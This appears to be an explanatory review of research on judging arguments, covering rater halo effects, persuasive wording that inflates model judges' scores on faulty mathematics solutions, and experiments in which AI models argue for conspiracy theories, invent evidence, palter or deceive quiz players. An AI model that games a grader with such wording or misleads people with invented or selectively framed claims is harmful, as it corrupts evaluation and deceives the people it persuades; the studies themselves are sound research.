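The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The instructions asked the crowd workers to look facts up, but they earned £0.60 for checking two answers for every kind of error, and many probably relied on tone. Complicated language, by contrast, made no significant difference to how many factual errors the crowd workers marked.

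The researchers' own percentages seem to rest on only about 50 to 60 answers per style, so the assertive answers may not really have contained more errors than the others. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. But neither point explains why the crowd workers missed so many errors in the assertive answers.

Overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 in this study. That figure is harder to interpret because the assertiveness score came from an item labelled "Persuasiveness", which asked how "assertive and persuasive" the response was, so raters had no clear way to record that they found a cautious answer convincing.

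The 2023 experiment used models that are now obsolete. Its finding about readers may well hold up better than its error rates, but newer models make different mistakes, and the effect on their answers could be much larger or smaller. The effect matters beyond evaluation because developers also train models on people's approval.

### Persuasive wording and model judges

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether persuasive wording changes the scores that model judges give to mathematics solutions. GPT-4o wrote solutions containing mistakes for up to 100 problems from each of six mathematics tests. Fourteen model judges then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without added persuasive wording. The wording had nothing to do with the mathematics, so a fair judge would have given the persuasive version the same score or a lower one.

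The table covers four of the judges on all six tests, or 24 cases for each technique. The paper highlights the average change in the cases where the score rose. The last column averages all the published changes, including the decreases.

| Technique | Added wording | Change when the score rose | Change over all 24 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge has approved such reasoning before | +3.6% | +3.2% |
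| Reciprocity | The author's effort deserves a fair reward | +2.3% | +2.2% |
| Identity | The judge values logic, as this solution does | +2.3% | +1.8% |
| Authority | An expert has checked the solution | +2.5% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | The judge has the expertise to see its merits | +1.2% | +0.4% |
| Majority | Most people agree with the solution | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| Pity | The author worked in difficult circumstances | +0.9% | −1.0% |

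Scores rose by an average of about 1% across all techniques and cases, or 0.04 points on the five-point scale. The largest single rise was 8%, when an appeal to consistency raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on one test from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-4o gave slightly lower scores on average when solutions included the persuasive wording, and on all six tests it scored solutions lower when they claimed majority support.

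The bias is real for some techniques but small, and it mattered far less than the judges' ordinary leniency. Without any persuasion, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave these faulty solutions an average of about 4.1 out of 5, and GPT-4o gave them about 3.0. Some partial credit is reasonable, since a solution can contain one mistake and several correct steps.

Small biases can still decide close comparisons. When one judge compared pairs of faulty solutions to 100 problems, adding an appeal to consistency to the first solution raised its share of wins from 36% to 42%, mostly because fewer comparisons ended in ties. Combining two persuasion techniques raised another set of scores by as much as 10.6%. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion reduced some of the effects, but asking it to explain its reasoning first tended to increase them, because the persuasive claims then appeared in the explanation.

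All the judges date from April 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder or easier to influence. Mathematics is also a favourable case, since a judge can check each step. An argument about bus fares gives a judge less to check. A sentence such as "transport experts agree" may also be legitimate evidence there, so it is harder to say how much adding it should change a fair judge's score.

### Halo effects in essay scoring

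A rater's overall impression sometimes affects scores that are meant to be separate, which psychologists call a halo effect. For example, a teacher who likes an essay's argument may also mark its grammar generously.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked for halo effects in 12 model judges. The judges scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on five criteria. The average correlation between a judge's scores on different criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across the judges, but this alone is not evidence of a halo effect, because good writers tend to do well on all five.

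To remove the writers' real ability from the comparison, Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. Suppose the model predicts 6, 5 and 7 for an essay on three criteria, and the judge gives it 8, 7 and 9, two points above each prediction. If the same judge scores another essay one point below the prediction on every criterion, that suggests a general liking or dislike is moving all the scores together. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between these differences.

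The measure of halo averaged 0.26 across the model judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli calculated the same measure for trained human raters and got a value close to zero on one set of English essays and 0.26 on a second. By his preregistered test, the model judges showed more halo than people, but they passed the threshold by only 0.016.

But the models and the people had scored different essays in different languages. When Sunkavalli also had the models score the English essays and analysed the models and people together, the result reversed.

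| English essays | Median model judge | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human raters' measured halo rose sharply because the new analysis included the models, even though the raters' scores hadn't changed. Halo figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the essays and the analysis match. Sunkavalli considers the comparison with people unresolved, partly because he ran the second analysis only after seeing the first result.

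When six of the cheaper models scored each criterion in a separate request instead of all five at once, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. Some remaining halo is to be expected, because the judge still reads the whole essay each time and can form the same impression of it.

Judging each criterion in a separate request doesn't necessarily make the scores more accurate. In September 2026 Rao and Callison-Burch tested three model judges on nine sets of texts that people had already rated, asking about the criteria separately and together. The judges were more accurate by 1.5, 1.4 and 0.3 percentage points when they judged all the criteria together. Most of the first two gains came from one set of learners' essays, and without it those two judges did slightly worse when they judged everything together. Switching methods changed between 12% and 24% of individual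 verdicts, more than repeating the same requests did.

The two findings are compatible because a judge's accuracy here means its agreement with human ratings, which may themselves contain halo effects. In HelpSteer2, people's scores for correctness closely follow their scores for helpfulness, so a judge that lets helpfulness influence correctness could agree with the labels better than one that judges correctness strictly. To test whether separate requests help, researchers need texts whose accuracy and validity they have established without relying on such ratings.

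### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to test whether scores measure different things. Researchers measure several properties, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in one table, which Campbell and Fiske called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

For arguments, one method could be a rubric on which a model judge scores persuasiveness, accuracy and validity. The other could test each property directly, with an opinion experiment for persuasiveness, a claim check by professional fact-checkers for accuracy, and a verdict from logicians for validity. The invented matrix below shows what the results might look like if the rubric worked.

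| | Rubric: persuasiveness | Rubric: accuracy | Rubric: validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric: accuracy | 0.30 | | |
| Rubric: validity | 0.25 | 0.35 | |
| Opinion experiment | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Claim check | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Logicians' verdict | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

Campbell and Fiske first look for convergent validity, meaning that two methods of measuring the same property should agree. The two methods do agree here, with correlations of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.65. Discriminant validity is evidence that scores meant to measure different properties really do. It requires those three correlations to be higher than the ones between different properties, both across methods (at most 0.20 here) and within the rubric (at most 0.35). The pattern of correlations between properties should also be similar for both methods. If the correlations among the three direct tests are 0.15, 0.10 and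 0.20, and the corresponding rubric correlations are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.35, then the rubric correlations are a little too high but are ranked correctly.

The next matrix uses the same direct tests with a rubric that fails.

| | Rubric: persuasiveness | Rubric: accuracy | Rubric: validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric: accuracy | 0.85 | | |
| Rubric: validity | 0.80 | 0.85 | |
| Opinion experiment | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
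| Claim check | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Logicians' verdict | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The three rubric scores are almost the same score. The validity score correlates at 0.40 with the opinion experiment and only 0.20 with the logicians' verdict, so it is a better measure of persuasiveness than of validity. Someone who compared each rubric score only with its own direct test would see three positive correlations and might conclude that the rubric works moderately well.

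A common measure of reliability would even favour the failing rubric. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely a set of scores move together. For k scores with equal variances and an average correlation of r, it is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The average correlation within the rubric is 0.30 in the first matrix and about 0.83 in the second, which gives alphas of 0.56 and 0.94. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) notes that errors that occur together can raise alpha, so the judge with the highest alpha need not be the most accurate. A better check is to measure, for each line of a rubric, how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects an answer whose correct label is known.

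The matrix is informative only if the methods are really different. Two model judges from different companies often make the same mistakes, so they may not count as two methods. Rao and Callison-Burch took the items on which a specialised scoring model called Jev most confidently disagreed with human labels, and compared its answers with those of three ordinary language models. The three models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, about twice as many as independent errors would produce. Agreement between such judges would look like convergent validity even if none of them measured the property.

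Methods meant to measure the same property can also give different results. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared nine automated persuasion tests, which ranked models so differently that it would be unclear which test should be used for the persuasiveness row.

### Properties that really occur together

A defender of the failing rubric could reply that its scores correlate because the properties it measures do. Writers who check their figures may also reason carefully and express themselves well. In that case, a rater who gives an essay similar marks for everything could be scoring it accurately.

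This is a reasonable objection to any study that relies on correlations between raw scores. The matrix partly answers it, because the direct tests would also correlate if the properties really occurred together in these arguments, and their correlations are 0.20 or lower. But these low correlations could also result from noise in the direct tests. An opinion experiment with few participants gives a noisy result for each argument, which pushes correlations towards zero even when the properties are closely linked.

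An experiment can separate the two explanations more clearly by changing one property while keeping the others fixed. Suppose researchers write four versions of a bus-fare leaflet, combining a true or false sales figure with plain or confident wording. They show each version to a different group of raters, who score its accuracy out of ten.

| | Plain wording | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| True sales figure | 8.0 | 8.5 |
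| False sales figure | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Because every combination occurs equally often, wording and truth are unrelated in these leaflets. The false figure lowers the average score by 4.25 points, so the raters do notice it. But confident wording raises the average by 1.25 points, which the leaflets' actual accuracy can't explain. The effect is largest on the false version, where it does the most harm. Varying whether the inference is valid would make eight versions and allow the same test for validity.

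The confident version has to make exactly the same claims as the plain one. "Sales probably doubled" is a weaker claim than "sales doubled", so a rater may be right to score the two differently.

The experiment can detect halo more reliably in accuracy scores than in persuasiveness scores. Wording should not affect an accuracy score when the claims stay the same. But a false figure may justifiably lower a persuasiveness score, because readers who spot it may be less persuaded. To find out whether raters exaggerate that drop, researchers would have to compare it with how much each version changes readers' opinions.

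Hosking and colleagues ran one test of this kind on people by showing some of the chatbot answers under the wrong question. This made the answers irrelevant, but no less true and no more contradictory. The crowd workers still marked more factual errors and more contradictions in them, although the instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of the question. Only relevance had changed, so the raters must have let their judgement of it affect the others.

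Using different raters for each criterion would prevent one person's scores from influencing each other, but the raters could all still respond to the same irrelevant feature. In the assertiveness experiment, the people who marked errors did not rate assertiveness or overall quality, yet the tone still affected how many errors they found.

Good properties may not occur together in arguments written by models, even if they do in arguments written by people. A person who writes fluently and confidently about bus finances has often studied them, but a language model can write that way about almost anything, and will defend a false claim or a bad inference in the same style if asked. A rubric that works on student essays therefore needs to be tested on model-written arguments before anyone uses it to rate them.

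## Whether true arguments persuade better than false ones

Measuring persuasiveness and accuracy separately lets researchers check whether more accurate arguments are also more persuasive. There are good reasons to expect that they are. Someone arguing that a town can afford to halve its bus fare can cite the accounts, the sales figures and the budget, which all support one another. Someone who falsely argues that the town will lose no fare income has less evidence to cite, and a listener who knows the ticket figures may catch the mistake.

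False arguments may instead be more persuasive, because a dishonest speaker can invent the evidence an argument needs, such as a trial in which sales doubled, while an honest speaker can use only evidence that exists. Or truth may make no difference, because listeners can't check claims during a conversation and respond to anything that looks like a fact.

A "true argument" can mean one with a true conclusion or one whose supporting claims are true. The popularity argument reaches a true conclusion from a false premise, while a leaflet could contain only real figures and still reach the false conclusion that the town will lose no fare income. Most of the experiments below assign the persuader a true or false conclusion to argue for, and some also check whether its claims are true.

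### For and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 went on to have a short text conversation with an AI model, which argued for or against the theory. They then rated their belief again. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence for its side.

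The first three experiments used GPT-4o. Another model with web search scored the accuracy of the claims supporting the assigned side on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief change, arguing for | Belief change, arguing against | Accuracy, arguing for | Accuracy, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 65.0 | 77.2 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 67.5 | 87.0 |
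| Standard, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 85.6 | 89.9 |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o promoted the theories about as effectively as it debunked them, although its claims were much less accurate when it promoted them. The confidence intervals are consistent with a small advantage for either side, but not one of more than about four points. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to.

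There was no control group. If just talking about a theory raised belief by one point, the table would overstate the effect of promotion by one point and understate the effect of debunking by the same amount. Earlier studies with this set-up found almost no change in control groups, so any error is probably small.

In the third experiment, the model was told to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The effect of debunking was about two points smaller than in the second experiment, a difference that could easily be chance, while the effect of promotion was more than seven points smaller. So permission to invent evidence mainly helped the false side. Both original predictions seem partly right, in that the true side has better evidence, but a model arguing the false side can make up the difference by lying.

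Some of the drop in promotion came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory truthfully but didn't. Belief fell by 14.4 points in this group, where the model often ended up arguing against the theory after it began presenting accurate information. The published figures imply that belief rose by about 7.8 points in the other 85%, since 0.85 × 7.8 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5. Less effective arguments therefore account for a little over half of the drop, and failures to promote the theory account for the rest.

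When the researchers compared only conversations in which the model would have followed either instruction, truthful debunking beat truthful promotion by 3.1 points (confidence interval 0.1 to 6.1). This is weak evidence for an advantage of uncertain size. The researchers also recruited the second and third groups separately. The average age was 59 in the second group and 48 in the third, so the groups may have differed in other ways that affected the comparison.

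### Large changes, ratings and corrections

In the first experiment, the average changes were similar, but 16% of people in the debunking group moved at least 40 points in the intended direction, compared with 7% in the promotion group. Promotion more often produced small changes. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind.

The rating scale may explain part of this. The average participant started at 55, which leaves 55 points to move down but only 45 to move up. Someone who started at 65 could have moved 40 points away from the theory but not 40 points towards it. Researchers could correct for this by comparing people who started equally far from the two ends of the scale.

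Participants in the first experiment rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI. They also said it was more collaborative and gave them more new information. Their trust in AI rose more after the AI had misled them than after it had debunked the theory. The results of the second experiment were similar, though the difference in trust was not statistically significant. This may be because people had chosen theories they found partly believable, so the promoting AI could agree with them while the debunking AI had to challenge them. The false side got better ratings but didn't change beliefs significantly more, which is another reason not to use ratings to measure persuasion.

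In one pooled result covering all four experiments, the debunking AI was instead ahead by 0.23 standard deviations. But the paper's discussion repeats that participants preferred the promoting AI, so the pooled result may have the wrong sign.

After the promotion conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI might have lied to them. A new instance of GPT-4o then read the whole conversation and rebutted the false claims in it. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its level before the promotion conversations. One participant in the second experiment began with a belief of 49 in the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their belief rose to 99 after the AI promoted the theory and fell to 10 after the correction.

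In the fourth experiment, participants in both groups had a correction conversation, which reversed the effect of promotion but left the effect of debunking in place. True beliefs therefore had an advantage once somebody checked the arguments. But these corrections were close to ideal, because they came within minutes from a source with access to exactly what the AI had said. Few people misled in ordinary life get anything similar.

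### Four later models

The fourth experiment used four leading models from early 2026, which kept their normal safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence. These are the results when the researchers told them to promote a theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Claims rated false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
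| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

When told to debunk, Claude, Grok and Gemini lowered belief by 17.1, 18.5 and 25.3 points respectively. Gemini was better at debunking, and the other two were slightly better at promotion. The results also show no sign that making more false claims increases persuasion, since Claude made the fewest and raised belief the most. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in much more than honesty.

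GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and openly refused in another 15.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved similarly in the False Claim test, where it often corrected the claim it was supposed to defend. GPT-5.2's result shows that a capable model can have safeguards that favour the truth, though the other three models' safeguards did not. GPT-5.2 might still be good at promoting conspiracy theories if it tried.

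Participants in this experiment also wrote a mock social-media post before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. When Claude, Grok or Gemini promoted the theory, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

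This is the clearest advantage for truth in the study. It also appeared among people whose beliefs had not moved towards the AI's side, so it can't just reflect a difference in how many people the AI convinced. People may be more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. However, these were stated intentions about imaginary posts, and the researchers had good ethical reasons not to test real ones.

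It is also unclear how far the results apply to falsehoods that are not conspiracy theories. The automated checker rated 91% of the participants' theories false and 2% true, so most were suitable examples of false conclusions. But conspiracy theories are dramatic and often unfamiliar in their details, which may have made up for weak evidence. An ordinary false claim, such as an incorrect forecast of bus-ticket sales, would not have that appeal. The participants had also picked theories they couldn't dismiss, which probably favoured false theories with unusually convincing evidence.

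### Misleading people with true claims

Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, would explain how the truth-constrained model could still promote false theories. Costello and colleagues suggest that it emphasised suspicious-looking facts, left out context (as the trial argument leaves out the closed bridge), and put true claims side by side to imply something false.

The claim-by-claim scores gave little sign of this. The truth-constrained model's supporting claims scored 85.6 on average when it promoted a theory, and the checker rated only 5.9% of them as false. Most of these conversations argued for a false conclusion and belief in it rose, but someone who saw only the claim scores might take the conversations for reliable information. Even in the most accurate quarter of the promotion conversations, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three GPT-4o experiments.

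These figures don't prove that true claims did all the persuading. Conversations in the third experiment contained about 12 checkable claims each, so a false rate of 5.9% means an average of about 0.7 false claims per conversation. Persuasion in some conversations may have depended on a single false claim, as with the bus leaflet that had nine true claims and one false one that mattered. A better test of paltering would use only conversations with no false claims, and compare the change in belief with the change when the AI includes the missing context.

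Some older evidence suggests that presentation alone can change how people interpret facts. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how AI models distort factual information, cites psychology experiments in which the order of arguments and the precision of numbers affected people's judgements. Checking that every number in a text is correct would not detect either effect.

Persuaders seem to palter (mislead using only true statements) mainly when they aren't allowed to lie. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,563 conversations in which AI models or people could lie to defend an assigned answer. Only 1.4% contained misleading statements but no false ones. This figure is approximate because raters often disagreed about which statements were misleading. It suggests that instructions to be truthful may replace some lies with paltering,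 in which case an improvement in the accuracy score would exaggerate the improvement in honesty.

### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on quiz questions, which have known answers. Participants answered ten questions with two options each, covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some answered alone. Others chatted about each question with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model), who tried to steer them towards the right or the wrong answer. The researchers paid participants for correct answers and human persuaders for successful persuasion. A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3, also from 2024, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories.

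People followed Claude's advice 89% of the time when it was truthful and 46% of the time when it was deceptive. People who answered alone, the fair comparison, were already right 70% of the time. They would have agreed with most of the truthful advice without hearing it, so the gap between 89% and 46% overstates the advantage of truth.

| Persuader | Correct alone | Correct after truthful persuasion | Correct after deceptive persuasion |
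|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it was truthful and lowered it by 15.1 points when it was deceptive. For DeepSeek, the figures were 8.3 and 17.5. By this measure, deception was more effective than truthful persuasion for both models, while the two were equally effective for the human persuaders.

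The result changes if we account for how many answers each kind of persuasion could change. In the experiment with Claude, about 30% of answers started out wrong, so the 12.2-point gain from truthful persuasion is equivalent to correcting 41% of them. About 70% started out right, so the 15.1-point loss from deceptive persuasion is equivalent to overturning 22% of them. By this measure, truthful persuasion was nearly twice as effective. A third measure uses the odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Truthful persuasion by Claude roughly doubled the odds and deceptive persuasion roughly halved them, so their effects were about equal.

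Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the high starting accuracy may have made deception look more effective. They recommend questions that people answer correctly about half the time, so that accuracy could rise as much as it could fall. The quiz shows that AI models can persuade people of both right and wrong answers, but it would have to be repeated with such questions to show which is easier.

### The importance of confidence

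Jones and colleagues used 30 questions that people found harder, covering physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Each question had two options, and participants got about half right on their own. They then discussed some of the questions with a partner (GPT-4.5, GPT-5 or another person) assigned to argue for one of the answers.

To compare true and false answers fairly, the researchers looked at 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its earlier record didn't reveal whether it was right. The AI persuaded the participant 81% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 71% when it argued for the false one.

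Nearly all of this advantage came from people who had been confident in their answers. The researchers' statistical model predicts that at 50% confidence, the AI would persuade people who were wrong of the true answer 83% of the time, and people who were right of the false answer 82% of the time. At 90% confidence, the figures are 77% and 60%. Someone who is confidently right probably knows something that conflicts with the false argument, while someone who is unsure may not.

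This helps explain why Costello and colleagues found no overall advantage for truth when the AI could lie. They accepted only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75, where 50 meant completely unsure. A rating of 75 is halfway between unsure and certain, so it corresponds to about 50% confidence on the scale Jones and colleagues used. So every participant in the conspiracy experiments was in the range where Jones and colleagues would predict almost no advantage. Choosing uncertain people made the two sides easier to compare, but the result may not apply to someone who already knows the subject well.

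The truth advantage also seems to require a conversation. In another experiment, some participants got only a one-line hint stating the AI's answer. They switched to the true answer 25% of the time and to the false answer 32% of the time. Participants who talked with the AI under otherwise similar conditions switched 81% and 48% of the time, respectively. People may notice problems with a false answer only when the AI has to defend it.

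Human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the true answer and 33% when arguing for the false one. In the same experiment, GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with the true answer and 63% with the false one. This could mean that better persuaders depend less on the truth, but the experiment was too small to show that the advantage of arguing for the true answer differed between people and GPT-5.

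Part of the AI's advantage when arguing for true answers may also come from its own behaviour. Models sometimes gave up and admitted that the assigned answer was wrong, almost always when it was false. Without the 12 conversations in which this happened, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance, though the effect of confidence became stronger. The true answer was also usually the one the AI would have given without being told what to argue, so the AI may have been better at defending its own view. If so, truth would have no advantage on questions where the AI was mistaken.

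Confidence offers limited protection against false arguments. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to ask AI for help with things they don't know, where false arguments are about as persuasive as true ones.

### Accuracy in conversations with voters

The question of whom to vote for has no right answer, so election experiments can test whether true claims persuade better, but not whether true conclusions do. In December 2025 *Nature* published experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which AI models argued for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the 2,306 participants in the American experiment each talked to a model arguing for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The researchers told the models to rely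 on facts.

*AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that the conversations moved support by nearly four points out of 100 in the United States. Voters who opposed a candidate moved more. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that many of the shifts among opposition voters were 10 points or more across that study and a companion paper.

When the researchers stopped the models from using facts and evidence, the persuasive effect fell by more than half. The claims the models presented as facts were not always accurate, and models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. But according to Petrova, the models that made more false claims were not necessarily more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies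 are more compelling than truth".

These results fit the idea that listeners respond to apparent evidence without being able to tell how accurate it is. They don't show that a false claim persuades exactly as well as a true one. The models selected their own claims, and they may have used false ones where the facts didn't support their side or where they had less information. An inaccurate argument for one candidate and an accurate argument for another also differ in many ways besides accuracy. To isolate the effect of accuracy, researchers could give voters the same argument with either a correct or an invented statistic and measure how much each version changes their views.

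Such a test would also have to follow people over time, because most of the results above describe beliefs only minutes after a conversation. About a third of the shift in the voter study remained when researchers contacted participants again weeks later, but that figure doesn't separate the effects of true and false claims. True beliefs may last longer because people are more likely to come across evidence that supports them.

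People may also learn which persuaders to ignore. In the quiz experiment, participants became less likely to follow Claude's deceptive advice as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their response to its truthful advice didn't change significantly. Jones and colleagues found much less learning when nobody told participants the right answers. In one of their experiments, an AI that had argued for the wrong answer in the previous four conversations persuaded the participant in the fifth 89% of the time, compared with 90% for an AI that had been right in all four. In a matching experiment where participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 61% and 95%.

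## Whether logically stronger arguments persuade better

We might expect good logic to help an argument more than accuracy does, because readers may notice that a conclusion doesn't follow just by thinking about it, while they usually have to look something up to check a claim. There is less evidence about logic, though, because few studies measure both the logic of an argument and its effect on people.

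The most direct comparison comes from PERSUASIO, the debate platform that Jordan Robinson and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*. They ranked the same 22 debaters twice, first by how persuasive people found them and then by how they did under formal debating rules. All nine AI debaters ranked above all 13 humans for persuasiveness, but a human ranked first under the formal rules. The researchers conclude that the models' rhetorical polish doesn't reliably come with logical soundness, but it is doubtful whether the formal ranking measures logic.

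### The rules of a PERSUASIO debate

PERSUASIO adapts its rules from *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006), which reviews games in which each side tries to persuade the other. The first debater makes an opening claim, and the second argues against it. The platform keeps a list of each debater's commitments, which are the statements they have publicly accepted. It treats every sentence as one of six moves.

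| Move | Example | Effect on the speaker's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The town should halve the fare | Adds the claim |
| Why | Why should it? | None |
| Since | It should, since the town can afford it | Adds the reason |
| Question | What do you think of the current fare? | None |
| Concede | I accept that the town can afford it | Adds the opponent's claim |
| Retract | I no longer say that sales would double | Removes the claim |

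The rules also limit how a debater can reply to each move. For example, a debater asked "why?" can give a reason, make a supporting claim or retract the original claim. A turn can contain up to five sentences.

A debater wins if the opponent concedes the debater's opening claim or retracts their own. Conceding a smaller point doesn't end the debate. If nobody has won after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes when a human is taking part, the result is a draw.

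Prakken gives an example in which Paul claims his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga agrees that it has one but cites newspaper reports of airbags going off without cause. Paul replies that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then says the car isn't safe because its top speed is very high, and Paul retracts his claim. Olga would win under PERSUASIO's rules.

### Two rankings of 22 debaters

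The human debaters were computer-science students at the University of Liverpool. The AI debaters were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three versions. The basic version wrote its own replies. In the multi-agent version, several copies of the model with different instructions drafted sentences, and another copy picked the most persuasive ones. The third version also retrieved examples from a database of political arguments.

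Every debate was about government intervention in British healthcare, immigration and welfare, and each debater argued an assigned left-wing or right-wing position. Of the 192 debates, 144 were between two AI debaters, 36 between a human and an AI, and 12 between two humans.

To measure rated persuasiveness, the researchers showed crowd workers four-turn excerpts from two debates and asked which of two speakers had argued more persuasively. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs of excerpts, for a total of 9,702 judgements. The logical ranking used debate results, with a draw counting as half a win for each side. The researchers produced both rankings with the Bradley-Terry model. These are the AI debaters' places out of 22.

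| AI debater | Rated persuasiveness | Logical ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, multi-agent | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-4o, multi-agent with retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, basic | 9 | 12 |
| Grok 3, multi-agent | 4 | 3 |
| Grok 3, multi-agent with retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| Mistral Medium, basic | 8 | 2 |
| Mistral Medium, multi-agent | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium, multi-agent with retrieval | 6 | 5 |

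Each model achieved its best rank for rated persuasiveness with retrieval, but GPT-4o and Grok 3 also had their worst ranks for logic with it. The student who ranked first for logic ranked only 15th for rated persuasiveness.

Humans took five of the top ten places in the logical ranking (the paper's text gives six, but its table lists five) and all of the bottom eight. AI debaters ranked higher on average, at 8th place compared with about 14th for humans.

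The reported distance between the two rankings is 0.381, which is the share of pairs of debaters that they put in a different order. This amounts to 88 of the 231 possible pairs. Grouping the pairs by which debaters they contain shows where the rankings agree.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Ordered differently | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human and an AI | 117 | 27 | 23% |
| Two humans | 78 | 39 | 50% |
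| Two AI debaters | 36 | 22 | 61% |
| All | 231 | 88 | 38% |

Two unrelated rankings would disagree on half of the pairs on average. Among humans, the debater who sounded more persuasive was no more likely to do better in the debates, and among AI debaters, the more persuasive one was slightly less likely to. The agreement here therefore comes entirely from the AI debaters' tendency to beat humans on both measures.

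These are small groups, and Robinson and colleagues report no significance tests. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would still differ on 88 pairs or fewer roughly 6% of the time. The logical ranking is also noisy. Only 48 debates included a student, so each student's place depends on about five results. Many debaters never faced each other, and the basic version of Mistral Medium came second without debating a human. To find out how much of the difference between the rankings is noise, the researchers could hold more debates, split them into two halves and compare the logical rankings from each half.

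### What a win measures

A debate ends when one side concedes. The AI debaters assess for themselves whether they have conceded, and the platform has no independent judge of whether they should have. The logical ranking may therefore partly measure how often models fail to concede when they should.

Suppose one debater never concedes, and two of her ten opponents concede to her. With each draw counted as half a win, her two wins and eight draws are worth six wins. A better reasoner persuades four of his ten opponents, concedes to four others who have good arguments, and draws with the remaining two. His record is worth only five wins, so he ranks below her.

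Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may be more willing to concede than others. They may have contributed to this by telling the agent that picked sentences in the multi-agent versions that conceding and retracting were the least persuasive moves. The time limit may also have affected the results, because a student who typed slowly could use up the time and get a draw.

Sorting sentences into moves introduces further errors. GPT-4o, which did the sorting for debates involving humans, had an F1 score of about 0.6 on a test of 60 sentences, where 1 means that it found every example of each move without any false alarms. Many of its mistakes were confusions between "why" and "question", which wouldn't change the result of a debate, but a mistake about a concession could.

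Even with perfect sorting, a win wouldn't show that the winner's arguments were valid, because a PERSUASIO debater can follow all the rules and still win with an invalid argument. Olga beats Paul by pointing out that his car has a high top speed, but a fast car can be safe. Prakken, following Lauri Carlson, distinguishes logic, which defines when a statement is true, from the rules of a dialogue, which define when an utterance is appropriate.

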